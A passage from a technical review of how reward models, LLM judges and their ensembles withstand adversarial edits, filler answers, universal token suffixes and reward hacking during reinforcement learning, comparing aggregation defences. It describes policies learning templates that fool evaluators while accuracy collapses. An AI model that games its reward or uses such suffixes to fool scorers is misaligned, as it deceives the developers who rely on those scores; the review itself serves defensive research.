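Here $y_{<i}$ is the response so far, $\pi$ is the policy's probability for the token, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on fluency. The first term is an approximation, because the reward model was trained on finished responses but is scoring an unfinished one. To produce a good response with a low score, they start from a well-behaved policy and minimise the reward instead.

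They compared this with two methods that ignore the reward model: random changes, and a language model that rewrites responses according to a list of attributes. Both found many bad responses that scored too high, but they were poor at finding good responses that scored too low. The first kind of error is the worrying one for edit attacks, because it is what an attacker wants, and both methods found it without any guidance from the model under attack.

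Pathmanathan and Huang then used the failures to retrain the reward model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral. They generated new responses for only 5% of the training pairs and added the misjudged ones to the data with the correct preference. On average, the retrained model lost less accuracy when another language model made the test responses wordier, repeated or misspelled harmful phrases, or put harmful words in capitals. For capitals alone, the results were slightly worse than before retraining.

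After retraining, accuracy on unchanged text fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other, a drop of about 3 and 9 pairs out of 512 in each test set. The starting accuracy matters more, because a reward model that misranks more than 30% of ordinary pairs already makes many errors that an attacker could use, and retraining did not reduce them.

### Reward models that score reasoning steps

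A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually to a math problem, instead of giving the whole solution one score. *Reward Under Attack* tests three of them, two from Skywork and one from the Qwen series. Rephrasing a solution or making it wordier changed the scores of the two models with 7 billion parameters by less than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the vast majority of cases. These two models look robust by the standard of *reWordBench*.

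The reward models were much worse at detecting when a solution no longer made sense. When the researchers paired each solution with an unrelated question, the larger Skywork model's score typically fell by about 0.8, while Qwen's hardly changed. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, Qwen's score fell sharply for some solutions but stayed high for many others. Skywork penalised the false assumptions less strongly overall. Combining the two models could help with mismatched questions, because taking the minimum of the two scores would select Skywork's low score.

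The attack searches for one sequence of tokens that raises the scores of many flawed solutions. This is harder than the task in Tamber and colleagues' test, where the search could tailor its edits to a single response. The search uses gradients on solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers then add the sequence to solutions from the 2025 AIME, which the search did not use.

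| Model | Average score before the attack | After the attack | Change on 2025 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.954 (100 tokens) | +0.619 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287 | 0.352 (50 tokens) | +0.070 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 | 0.437 (100 tokens) | −0.042 |

Against the small Skywork model, the sequence works on almost any flawed solution. It consists mostly of formatting and of connecting words common in mathematical writing. An attacker needs to find it only once and can then reuse it. A policy in training could also learn to end every solution with it. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, policies reached process rewards above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. The researchers attribute 43% of the gain in reward to style.

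Skywork scores a solution by its last step, so an attacker who adds text at the end has to fool the model only once. Qwen uses the lowest score of any step. The researchers suggest that the attack on Qwen failed for this reason, because raising one step's score lowered the scores of others. If they are right, using the minimum as the aggregator helps even when all the scores come from one model.

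Other factors could explain the difference between the two families. They have different training objectives, and the researchers put the tokens after the solution for Skywork but before it for Qwen. The average score for Qwen also fell from 0.658 to 0.437 under a search meant to raise it. A search that adds nothing useful should at worst leave the score about where it was, so this one may have been too weak. Rerunning the attack on Qwen with the last step's score instead of the minimum would help separate the effect of the rule from that of the model.

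## Edited text and corrupted scores against combined scorers

An experimenter can test a combined scorer by editing the text that its members score, or by changing their scores directly. Each member scores the edited text separately, so the first test measures how many of them give wrong scores because of the edit. In the second test, the experimenter chooses how many scores are wrong, so the result shows how well the aggregator handles that number of wrong scores, but not how easily one edit could produce them.

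### Empty answers against a learned aggregator

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a learned aggregator for panels of judges and tried it on answers meant to fool them. Their method, also called CARE, assumes that each judge's score depends on the response's true quality and on hidden causes, such as length, that push several judges in the same direction. The version in the attack test, CARE-Tensor, allows for one hidden cause. A response is good or bad and the hidden cause is present or absent, which makes four possible states. The method estimates them without labels:

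1. From the judges' scores on many responses, it estimates which judges stay correlated once quality and the hidden cause are accounted for.
2. It sorts the judges into three groups that are roughly independent of one another within each state.
3. It multiplies the three groups' scores together for each response, averages the products, and finds the four sets of mean scores and their frequencies that best reproduce these averages.
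4. It labels the states with the highest scores, along the main direction in which the judges vary together, as good.
5. For each response, it uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that the response belongs to a good state.

Suppose good responses get high scores from all three groups, while bad responses with some quirk get high scores from two groups and a low score from the third. A majority vote accepts the bad responses. CARE can learn that this pattern of scores usually means the quirk is present, and reject those responses. But if the quirk raises all three groups' scores to the level of a good response, CARE can't tell the bad responses from the good ones.

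For the attack test, Zhao and colleagues replaced answers with six fixed fillers from earlier research, such as a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that might introduce a solution. A judge is given the question, the correct answer and the filler, and decides whether the filler answers the question correctly. No filler does, so every acceptance is a false positive. The judges are open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The baselines are a majority vote and weak supervision, which estimates each judge's reliability from its agreement with the others but doesn't model hidden causes.

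| Aggregator | Lowest false positive rate | Highest | Average over the six fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 44.1% | 67.4% | 57.7% |
| Weak supervision | 50.4% | 58.7% | 54.3% |
| CARE-Tensor | 0% | 49.6% | 28.2% |

On average, the panel's majority vote accepted filler answers with no content more than half the time, which is the clearest evidence here that its members make the same errors on manipulated text. CARE roughly halved that rate, but unevenly. It rejected two of the six fillers every time and accepted the other four between 37.1% and 49.6% of the time.

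These figures cover only wrong answers. An aggregator that rejected everything would score 0%, so the test also needs to measure how often CARE accepts correct answers. The lack of correct answers may also have affected the fitting. CARE learns from the scores of the same responses whose quality it estimates, and if all of them are wrong, it would still label the highest-scoring state as good. The jump from 0% to nearly 50% between similar fillers may then depend more on how the states happened to form than on robustness. Zhao and colleagues also choose CARE-Tensor's settings by their performance on held-out data. If they did so here with only wrong answers, they would have favoured whichever setting rejected the most.

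The test includes neither a plain average nor a single judge, so it can't show whether the panel was better than one of its members. The attack also wasn't adaptive, since nobody chose the fillers to target CARE. An attacker who could try all six fillers on each question would succeed at least 49.6% of the time, because one filler alone succeeds that often.

### Restyled answers

Zhao and colleagues included a plain average in another test on edited text. GPT-4 restyled a set of answers by adding either emojis and decorative formatting or a fake citation. Judges scored the original and restyled answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the average size of the change in the combined score, regardless of direction. The version of CARE in this test, CARE-SVD, handles continuous scores and uses only the correlations between pairs of judges.

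| Aggregator | Emojis and formatting | Fake citation |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.919 | 0.824 |
| Plain average | 0.506 | 0.325 |
| Weak supervision, discrete scores | 1.229 | 0.754 |
| Weak supervision, continuous scores | 0.508 | 0.271 |
| CARE-SVD | 0.375 | 0.233 |

CARE's scores moved 26% less than the plain average's for the emojis and 28% less for the citation. However, any aggregator whose scores vary little does well on this measure, and one that gave every answer a 5 would look perfectly robust. CARE-SVD is clearly more useful than such an aggregator, because on six ordinary datasets its scores were closer to the reference ratings than every other method's, with errors about 17% smaller than the plain average's. But part of its apparent stability could come from a narrower spread of scores.

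The measure also doesn't show whether the edits raised the scores. A reader who noticed a fake citation would probably mark the answer down, so the most stable aggregator isn't necessarily the best for that edit.

### When the hidden cause looks like quality

To separate quality from the other hidden causes of judges' scores, CARE-SVD assumes that quality is the cause that most strongly moves the scores together, and that the others are weaker or affect only some judges. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a panel of ten language models, two human annotators and two simple programs, one of which scored responses by length. CARE found one factor that the scores of both humans and most of the stronger models followed. The scores of the length program and one small Gemma model closely followed another. CARE could separate length from quality because length drove only a few of the scores.

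However, if an attacker finds a kind of edit that raises nearly every judge's score, that edit can become the strongest shared cause of the scores, and CARE-SVD would then treat it as quality. In a simulation where a hidden cause dominated the correlations, the accuracy of CARE-SVD and the simpler aggregators fell towards chance. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but only after the researchers had supplied the correct grouping of the judges and used some labelled examples to identify the good states. This fits Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores alone can't separate quality from an error that all members share.

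CARE also needs enough examples of the flaw. CARE-Tensor's accuracy guarantee requires a number of responses that grows with $1/\pi_{\min}^2$, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the share of responses in the rarest state. If that share is 1% instead of 10%, the guarantee requires 100 times as many responses. When an attacker first finds a new edit, almost no responses contain it, so CARE could learn to recognise the edit only after it had become common.

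### Committees and other defences for judges

In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, inserted text fooled a committee of three judges less often than a single judge, but perhaps only because the search for that text didn't target the committee's verdict.

Research on attacks against judges has paid more attention to protecting single judges than to combining several. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested 15 attacks and seven defences with a framework called RobustJudge. In their tests, the attacker can insert anything into a response but can't see the competing response or change the judge's instructions. Some defences alter the text before the judge reads it, for example by paraphrasing it or splitting its words into different tokens (retokenisation), while others look for signs of manipulation. Retokenisation and a language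 model used as a detector were among the most effective defences, though they often somewhat reduced accuracy or usability.

A detector is similar to a second ensemble member with a veto. It checks for tampering instead of quality, so it may not share the judge's errors. Altering the text could also help an ensemble. If each member scored a different paraphrase, an edit that depended on exact wording would have to survive several paraphrases at once. This is only a suggestion, and an adaptive attacker could look for edits that survive them.

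Li and colleagues also attacked a commercial judging service on Alibaba's PAI platform. Conventional attacks failed, but an optimised response combined with a long suffix changed the service's verdict. If they had tried only the conventional attacks, they would have concluded that the service was robust. Testing an ensemble only on a fixed list of attacks could lead to the same mistake.

The 2026 survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* screened 863 works on the security of judges and selected 45 for review. It groups them by whether the judge is the target of an attack, a tool for one, a defence, or a means of evaluation. None of these categories covers combining judges. The survey accepted preprints only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations, so it may have missed recent work on the subject.

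### Replacing the mean with a robust one

Acharya and colleagues studied aggregation under attack by corrupting scores directly. In their panels, each judge rates a response on up to five attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, so its verdict is a list of numbers. Their method, RoPoLL, combines the lists with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. It finds that point step by step:

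1. Start from the plain mean of the judges' ratings.
2. Measure how far each judge's ratings are from the current estimate.
3. Give each judge a weight equal to one divided by that distance, so that distant judges count for less.
4. Take the weighted mean as the new estimate.
5. Repeat until the estimate hardly moves.

For example, suppose three judges give scores of 3.0, 3.2 and 9.0. The mean is 5.07. The first round of weighting lowers the estimate to 4.28, the second lowers it to 3.76, and further rounds bring it closer to the median, 3.2. With one score per judge, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median. RoPoLL therefore has no advantage over taking the median for an ensemble of standard reward models, which output one score each.

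The geometric median can differ from a median computed separately for each attribute when judges rate several attributes. Suppose a response deserves 2.5 out of 5 for both correctness and clarity, and a faulty judge gives it 0 and 5. Neither score is unusual by itself, but the pair is far from the other judges' pairs. Of the two methods, only the geometric median takes that distance into account.

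Acharya and colleagues tested panels of three judges on three public datasets. For each response, they replaced each judge's ratings with false ones at a set rate from 0% to 50%, independently of the other judges. They did not change any text. The next table gives the root-mean-square error, which measures how far the combined ratings typically were from the reference ratings.

| False ratings | Plain mean | Geometric median | Median of each attribute |
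|---|---|---|---|
| Huge values far outside the scale, at a rate of 40% | About 4,951 | About 9.2 | Close to the geometric median |
| Lowest or highest value at random for each attribute, at 30% | About 1.45 | 1.18 | Worse than the geometric median |
| All zeros, or the true ratings inverted | Within 0.3 of the geometric median | – | Close to the geometric median |

The first two rows come from HelpSteer 2, where ratings run from 0 to 4. The huge values make the mean look about 540 times worse, but an estimate that is off by 9.2 is also useless on that scale. A developer could avoid most of the problem by rejecting any rating outside the permitted range. The comparison is more relevant to reward models, whose scores have no fixed limits.

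The random extremes are a fairer test because they stay on the rating scale. Here the geometric median's error was 19% lower than the mean's, with the same three judges and compute. The panel, with 38 billion parameters in total, also did better than a single judge with 675 billion parameters, whose error was 1.55 when 30% of its ratings were also corrupted.

Without corruption, the geometric median was only slightly less accurate than the mean. Its error was at most 6.4% higher, and typically about 1% higher. Acharya and colleagues also replaced ratings with the reference ratings plus random noise. On the two datasets they report, all the aggregators became more accurate as the replacement rate rose, which suggests that the noisy replacements were closer to the reference ratings than the judges' own ratings were. The mean did slightly better than the geometric median in that test.

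Some judges fail in roughly the way the all-zeros test imitates. When a judge's output is malformed, the software that reads it records zeros. This happened to 0.59% of ratings on HelpSteer 2 and 3.38% on HelpSteer 3, and to 33% of one small Gemma model's ratings on HelpSteer 3. These failures have little to do with the content of the response, and a robust aggregator is sensible protection against them.

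### One edit reaches every judge

As Acharya and colleagues acknowledge, the geometric median works only if most of the judges are sound on a given response. With three judges, it tolerates one false set of ratings but not two. They corrupt each judge independently, so two judges rarely fail on the same response when the overall corruption rate is low, but an edited text goes to all the judges at once.

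Suppose that a fraction of the failures affects all three judges together and the rest occur independently in each judge. The table shows how often at least two of the three would be wrong.

| Overall share of false ratings | All failures independent | Half of failures shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 25.8% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

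When each judge fails on 10% of responses overall, the panel fails on 2.8% if the failures are independent and on 10%, the same as a single judge, if they are fully shared. A test that corrupts the judges' scores independently therefore exaggerates the panel's benefit most at low failure rates, where the benefit should be greatest.

Even when judges err independently, a majority vote is easier to fool than a single judge if an edit fools each judge more than half the time. None of the rates in Acharya and colleagues' tests exceeds 50%, but they are averages over all responses, and an attacker cares only about the responses under attack. If an edit has a 40% chance of fooling each of three judges, it fools at least two of them 35.2% of the time. If the chance is 90%, it fools at least two 97.2% of the time. Taking the minimum score would do better in this example, because the edit would have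 to fool all three judges, which happens 72.9% of the time.

Acharya and colleagues extended their theory to judges whose failures are correlated. They measured how often pairs of judges were accurate on the same responses, and found correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 on ordinary text. Three such judges are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The extended guarantee limits the error with probability at least

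$$1 - \frac{1}{\beta^2 N_{\text{eff}}}$$

where $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of judges and $\beta$ is a margin that has to stay below one half. With 1.5 effective judges this is always negative, so the guarantee promises nothing. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that it breaks down for panels this small. Their original formula for independent judges also gives a probability of at most 31% when there are only three. Their tests therefore provide better support for the geometric median than their guarantees do, and those tests don't include edits that mislead several judges at once.

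### Why fitted calibration withstands distorted scores

An aggregator can also learn how to interpret each judge's scores. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, trained aggregators on ten judges, each with instructions to rate one quality such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness. The targets came from a language model playing 14 kinds of people, including a child, a student and a professor. One aggregator was an additive model, which learns a separate curve $s_j$ for each judge's score $x_j$ and adds up the results:

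$$f(x_1,\dots,x_{10}) = \sum_{j=1}^{10} s_j(x_j)$$

On undistorted scores, the additive model explained 57.5% of the variance in the simulated ratings. A small neural network explained 57.8%, the plain mean 49.8% and the best single judge 35.3%.

Sprejer and colleagues then distorted the judges' scores in five ways, such as making the judges harsher, more generous or reluctant to use the ends of the scale. None of the distortions changed how any judge ranked the responses. The plain mean lost up to 40% of its explained variance, while the learned aggregators stayed fairly stable and the additive model did best.

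One would expect this if the aggregators were refitted after the distortion. Suppose a harsh version of a judge gives a 4 wherever it used to give a 6. The additive model can learn a new curve that treats a 4 as it once treated a 6, so its output doesn't change. In general, if a distortion $g_j$ never maps two scores to the same value, the curve $s_j(g_j^{-1}(\cdot))$ undoes it exactly. Without refitting, the aggregators' stability is harder to explain, especially for a uniform shift. The output of a linear model with fixed weights would move by the shift times the sum of its weights, much as the mean does. The linear model in the experiment also stayed fairly stable, so refitting seems likely.

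Explained variance also exaggerates the harm to the mean. Suppose the ratings have a variance of 4 and the mean explains half of it, with no systematic error. Adding one point to every score cuts the explained variance from 50% to 25%, but doesn't change which of two responses scores higher.

An edit attack changes the ranking of the responses, and a curve can't undo that. Suppose an edit raises a bad response's score from 3 to 8, while good responses also get an 8. The curve maps every 8 from that judge to the same value, so lowering the bad response's score also lowers the good responses' scores.

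A learned aggregator might still detect the edit from the other judges' scores. If edits often raise clarity but not truthfulness, high clarity combined with low truthfulness could be a sign of an edit. The additive model can't learn this rule because it adds each judge's contribution separately. A neural network could, but only if its training data included edited responses with correct ratings.

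Learning also introduces new weaknesses. The additive model relied least on the judges for honesty, harmlessness and depth of explanation, so an edit that made a response more harmful might hardly lower its combined score. An attacker could also corrupt the ratings used for training, a risk the plain mean avoids because it isn't trained. When half of the simulated raters avoided the ends of the scale, the learned aggregators explained less than 40% of the variance.

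### The missing comparison

None of these studies reruns the same edit attack from scratch, with equal budgets, against a single reward model, an ensemble and a learned aggregator, and no other study appears to. The direct tests on text use fixed changes, and they test judges instead of trained reward models. The strong searches attack one reward model at a time. Neither kind of study shows how much harder a search becomes when it targets a combined score.

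The experiment would not need much compute. Tamber and colleagues' gradient-guided search took about a day on one GPU for one reward model, so a similar search against the mean of the three Skywork models they tested would take about three days. The edits they already made against each model separately could serve as a transfer baseline. Fitting a learned aggregator to the three scores would take little extra compute, but the attacker would have to repeat the search against it.

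| Study | What changed | Target | Attack adapted to the target? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, fillers | Text: an empty filler replaced the answer | Panels of small open judges | No | Average false positive rate of 57.7% for a vote and 28.2% for CARE |
| Zhao and colleagues, restyling | Text: emojis and formatting, or a fake citation | Panels of small open judges | No | CARE's scores moved 26% to 28% less than the plain average's |
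| *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* | Text: inserted instructions or persuasion | A committee of three judges | Unclear | 39.4% success, against up to 73.8% for a single judge |
| Li and colleagues | Text: conventional attacks, then an optimised response with a long suffix | A commercial judging service | Partly | Conventional attacks failed and the combined one succeeded |
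| Tamber and colleagues | Text: noise, token swaps and substitutions | Single reward models | Yes | 93.3% to 99.3% success against the untrained model |
| Acharya and colleagues | Scores: random false ratings, independent across judges | Panels of three judges | No | Geometric median's error 19% lower than the mean's for random extremes |
| Sprejer and colleagues | Scores: distortions that kept each judge's ranking | Ten judges with different instructions | No | Plain mean lost up to 40% of its explained variance, while learned aggregators stayed fairly stable |

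## Search and reinforcement learning against combined scorers

Few researchers have tested edit attacks on combined scores, but best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning optimise for these scores whenever a developer uses them. The policy writes whole responses instead of editing a finished text, and both processes favour responses that the ensemble overrates.

### How a policy finds a flaw

Several recent studies train the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes a group of six or eight responses to one prompt, and the judges or reward models score each one. The optimiser raises the probability of responses that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. The updated policy writes the next group, so a habit that the scorers wrongly reward becomes more common from round to round.

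An edit search can tailor its changes to a single response, while reinforcement learning favors a behavior only if it raises the score on many prompts. Reinforcement learning should therefore find broad flaws in a scorer, such as a preference for long answers, more easily than token sequences that work on only one text.

The penalty for drifting from the original policy limits how far a habit spreads. Eisenstein and colleagues write the training objective as the average reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones. A standard result gives the policy that maximises this objective:

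$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original policy. Suppose a quirk appears in 1% of the original policy's responses and adds $c$ to the combined score, and that responses with and without it otherwise earn the same rewards. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of the quirk by $e^{c/\lambda}$. The table shows how common the quirk becomes if it adds one point to the score of each member it fools.

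| Penalty λ | One reward model, fooled | Mean of five, one fooled | Mean of five, all fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | Almost 100% | 36% | Almost 100% |
| 0.025 | Almost 100% | 97% | Almost 100% |

When the quirk fools only one of five members, averaging divides $c$ by five, which has the same effect on the quirk as a penalty five times as strong. The ensemble keeps the quirk rare under a strong penalty but not under a weak one. If all five members share the flaw, averaging makes no difference. Real training usually stops before the optimum, so the figures only illustrate the pattern.

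### Early results, 2023 and 2024

Coste and colleagues reported the most encouraging early results. A large reward model stood in for human judgement, labelling the training comparisons and later supplying the gold scores. They combined the scores of smaller reward models by taking the minimum or applying a variance penalty. In best-of-n sampling, these rules practically eliminated overoptimisation and improved performance by up to 70%, even with 25% noise in the training labels. In reinforcement learning, they reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small drift penalty prevented it.

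Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion. They compared ensembles of five reward models that differ in pretraining seed with ensembles of five that differ only in fine-tuning seed. The policies summarised Reddit posts, answered users as a helpful assistant, or wrote summaries faithful to their source. Two of these three tasks used human preference data.

The 25 largest reward models were similarly accurate on ordinary text, choosing the better Reddit summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. A model's picks also got higher scores from models that shared its pretraining than from models that didn't, and this gap did not disappear at larger model sizes. The members of an ensemble that differ only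 in fine-tuning seed therefore share many of the errors that selection exploits.

A larger reward model compared Reddit summaries selected by best-of-n sampling with ordinary responses from the policy. The selected summaries won 85.3% of the time on average with a single reward model as the scorer, 87.3% with the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% with the mean of a pretraining ensemble. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, so it could share their flaws. PaLM 2, which was not trained on those comparisons, also rated the pretraining ensemble's summaries higher. On the assistant task, its ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble, although both beat single models.

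The choice of ensemble members mattered more than the aggregation rule. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, while the minimum was generally worse than the others. More cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test than best-of-n sampling because it moved the policy much further. Best-of-n sampling can move a policy by a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 3.2 for 64 candidates. During reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's scores sometimes fell while the training objective kept improving. This happened most with single reward models, often with fine-tuning ensembles, and with pretraining ensembles only when the members were the smallest models. PaLM 2's evaluations showed more of these declines than the larger reward model's scores did, which suggests that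 an evaluator trained on the same data as the reward models misses some declines in quality.

Pretraining ensembles also failed to prevent several habits:

- On the assistant task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data contained lists, whether annotators had preferred or rejected them. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses did.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest sequence they shared with the original post also doubled. Annotators had preferred only slightly longer summaries.
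- Policies trained for faithfulness wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a summary that says less has fewer chances to be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues saw the same behaviors when they trained policies against individual ensemble members. They suggest that reward models disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses in their training data, but extrapolate similarly far from it. A policy that moves far enough can therefore reach text that all the members misjudge in the same way.

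The two studies used different labels and also measured training differently. Coste and colleagues recorded gold scores and drift throughout each run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each penalty roughly to convergence, and they point out that a policy partway through a run may not yet have the highest reward possible at that amount of drift. The ensembles in the earlier study may therefore have appeared successful partly because the policy had not finished exploiting them.

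WARM (Ramé et al., 2024) averages the parameters of several reward models instead of their scores. In its summarisation experiments, a policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this work covers only reward models that share their pretraining.

### An attacker trained to split two reward models

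Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy specifically to find responses that one reward model overrates. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a target model $R_1$ and a second model $R_2$. If the target scores a response above the original policy's average for that prompt, the attacker's reward is

$$R_1(x,y) - w\,R_2(x,y)$$

with $w$ between 8 and 12. Otherwise the attacker gets a lower reward. It therefore learns to write responses that the target rates above average and the second model rates as terrible.

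In the synthetic setting, where a larger reward model supplied the gold scores, the policy trained to find failures succeeded on 99.3% of training prompts and every test prompt, while TextFooler succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts. Ordinary training against the target was a much weaker attack, even when Bukharin and colleagues ran it for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The resulting policy's responses counted as successful attacks on only 7.6% of test prompts, because most were still good apart from minor quirks such as too much formatting.

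The 99.3% figure is weak evidence of how well an ensemble would resist attack, because the method searches for responses on which the two models disagree and depends on weighting the second model heavily. With equal weights, the success rate under the strict criterion fell from 92.9% to 16.4%. A response that the second model rates as terrible would normally also get a poor average from the two. The result is mildly encouraging for ensembles, because the two models in the synthetic setting had many flaws they did not share, even though they differed only in the random seed that set the order of their training data.

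Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may also miss responses that all the reward models wrongly rate highly. These shared errors matter most for an ensemble. To find them, an attack would have to reward responses with a high combined score and a low gold score, which requires gold scores during the search.

### When disagreement is informative

Bukharin and colleagues tested whether disagreement between the two reward models indicates poor quality. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score on ordinary responses from the policy (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation on responses from the trained attacker (−0.70).

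The second figure, a correlation of −0.70, is ambiguous because Bukharin and colleagues use one symbol for both the spread of the two scores and the weighted difference $R_1 - wR_2$. If the correlation refers to the weighted difference, it mostly reflects how well the second model's score tracks quality. They also trained the attacker to write responses that the second model scores low, so the correlation may not hold for attacks found in other ways.

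Still, the contrast may explain why penalizing disagreement among ensemble members has not consistently beaten averaging their scores. Early in training, when the policy still produces ordinary responses, the penalty mostly adds noise. It helps once the policy drifts into text that only some members overrate, but stops helping if the policy reaches text that all of them overrate.

Bukharin and colleagues then trained ordinary policies with two ensembles as rewards. One took the mean of the members' scores, and the other subtracted a tuned multiple of the standard deviation. They compared both with a single reward model retrained on about 1,000 of the attacker's responses, labelled as worse than ordinary ones. In the synthetic setting, policies trained with the retrained model earned gold scores at least as high as those trained with either ensemble, with minimal overoptimisation. With real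 preference data, the retrained model gave the most stable training of all the methods, and the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. The policy's peak score rose only slightly, so the advantage was mainly in later training. Tamber and colleagues' robust reward models also gave policies a small advantage, without an ensemble.

The comparison doesn't hold compute equal. Two rounds of adversarial training raised the total from 224 to 672 GPU-hours, while training one more reward model takes about 32. A developer could train many more ensemble members with the extra compute, although running them would take more compute too, and their shared errors would limit the benefit.

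### Less inflation, slightly better picks

Afrin and Shihab measured separately how much the scorer overrates the response it picks and how good that response is, two effects that training studies tend to mix. In their test on school mathematics problems, averaging the scores of all five judges reduced overrating by 0.107 on the judges' common scale, compared with the average single judge (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). The share of correct picks rose by only 2.8 percentage points.

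They also compared six ways of using the judges. Because each answer is either right or wrong, the results convert to simple counts.

| Rule | Problems with a correct pick, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge on separate data | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on error covariances | 13 |

The rules are at most four problems apart, and none differs reliably from the mean. They differ more in how much they overrate their picks. Every other rule except the covariance weights overrated its picks more than the mean did, and the best single judge did so by 0.104.

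The answers came from a very weak model, with 360 million parameters and a success rate of about 3%. Only 44 of the test problems had a correct answer among the 32 candidates, and selecting by the mean score gave a wrong answer on 32 of those 44. The results could differ with a stronger model or another task. The search was also mild, because the model that produced the candidates was not trained on the scores.

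### Four evaluators and a late collapse

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy for much longer, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve school mathematics problems. An evaluator read each solution and was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the policy's reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to "yes". In the basic version, the policy evaluated its own solutions. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, close to the result of training with the true answers.

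When training continued well beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or asserting that it was the only logical conclusion, and the evaluator approved them.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The combined reward was smoother, but accuracy collapsed late in training again. The policy had found templates that most evaluators rewarded.

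An average of logarithms penalizes a single low score more than an ordinary average does. Suppose three evaluators give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01. The ordinary average is 0.68, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.29. One very low probability would therefore have reduced the policy's reward a lot. The collapse happened anyway, which suggests that such low probabilities had become rare. SmolLM was also a poor choice as one of the four evaluators, since accuracy had already declined in an earlier test that used it alone.

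Adding evaluators had not kept accuracy stable, but showing the evaluator the true answer on 10% of the prompts did, by supplying outside evidence that the evaluators' own scores can't. With true answers on 1% of the prompts, or about one of the 96 in each update, accuracy declined only slightly. The logarithm may help explain why so few were enough. Suppose an empty template gains 0.05 in reward on ordinary prompts but loses 10 when the evaluator can see that the answer is wrong. At 1%, the average gain is about 0.05 and the average loss is 0.1, so using the template lowers the average reward.

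### Two judges with a filter

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result. They trained a Qwen3 policy of the same size to answer medical questions, using judges that rated each response against a written list of criteria. Their method, RaRE, changes the plain average of two judges' scores in two ways.

Confidence weighting computes the expected rating and the variance $V$ from the probabilities that a judge assigns to the ratings 1 to 5, then gives the judge a weight of $1/(1+V)$. A judge that puts all its probability on one rating has a weight of 1, while a judge split evenly between 1 and 5 has a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.2.

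When the judges' scores for a response differ by more than a set amount, typically 1.2 points on the five-point scale, the filter replaces that response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so the disputed response has no influence on the update.

The table shows the policies' scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses, but it was also one of the training judges, so the researchers had a second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, grade some of the policies again.

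| Source of the reward | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean | 30.7 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean with filter | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weighting | 33.0 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighting with filter | 36.4 | 35.5 |

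Neither the plain mean nor confidence weighting alone produced a better policy than the best single judge. With only the filter, the policy trained with Gemini and DeepSeek scored slightly above the best single-judge policy when GPT-4o-mini graded, but below the DeepSeek-only policy when GLM-5.3-Flash graded. Combining weighting with the filter produced the best policy under both graders. That policy also beat one trained with the more expensive GPT-4o as the only judge, and its judges cost about a quarter as much to run.

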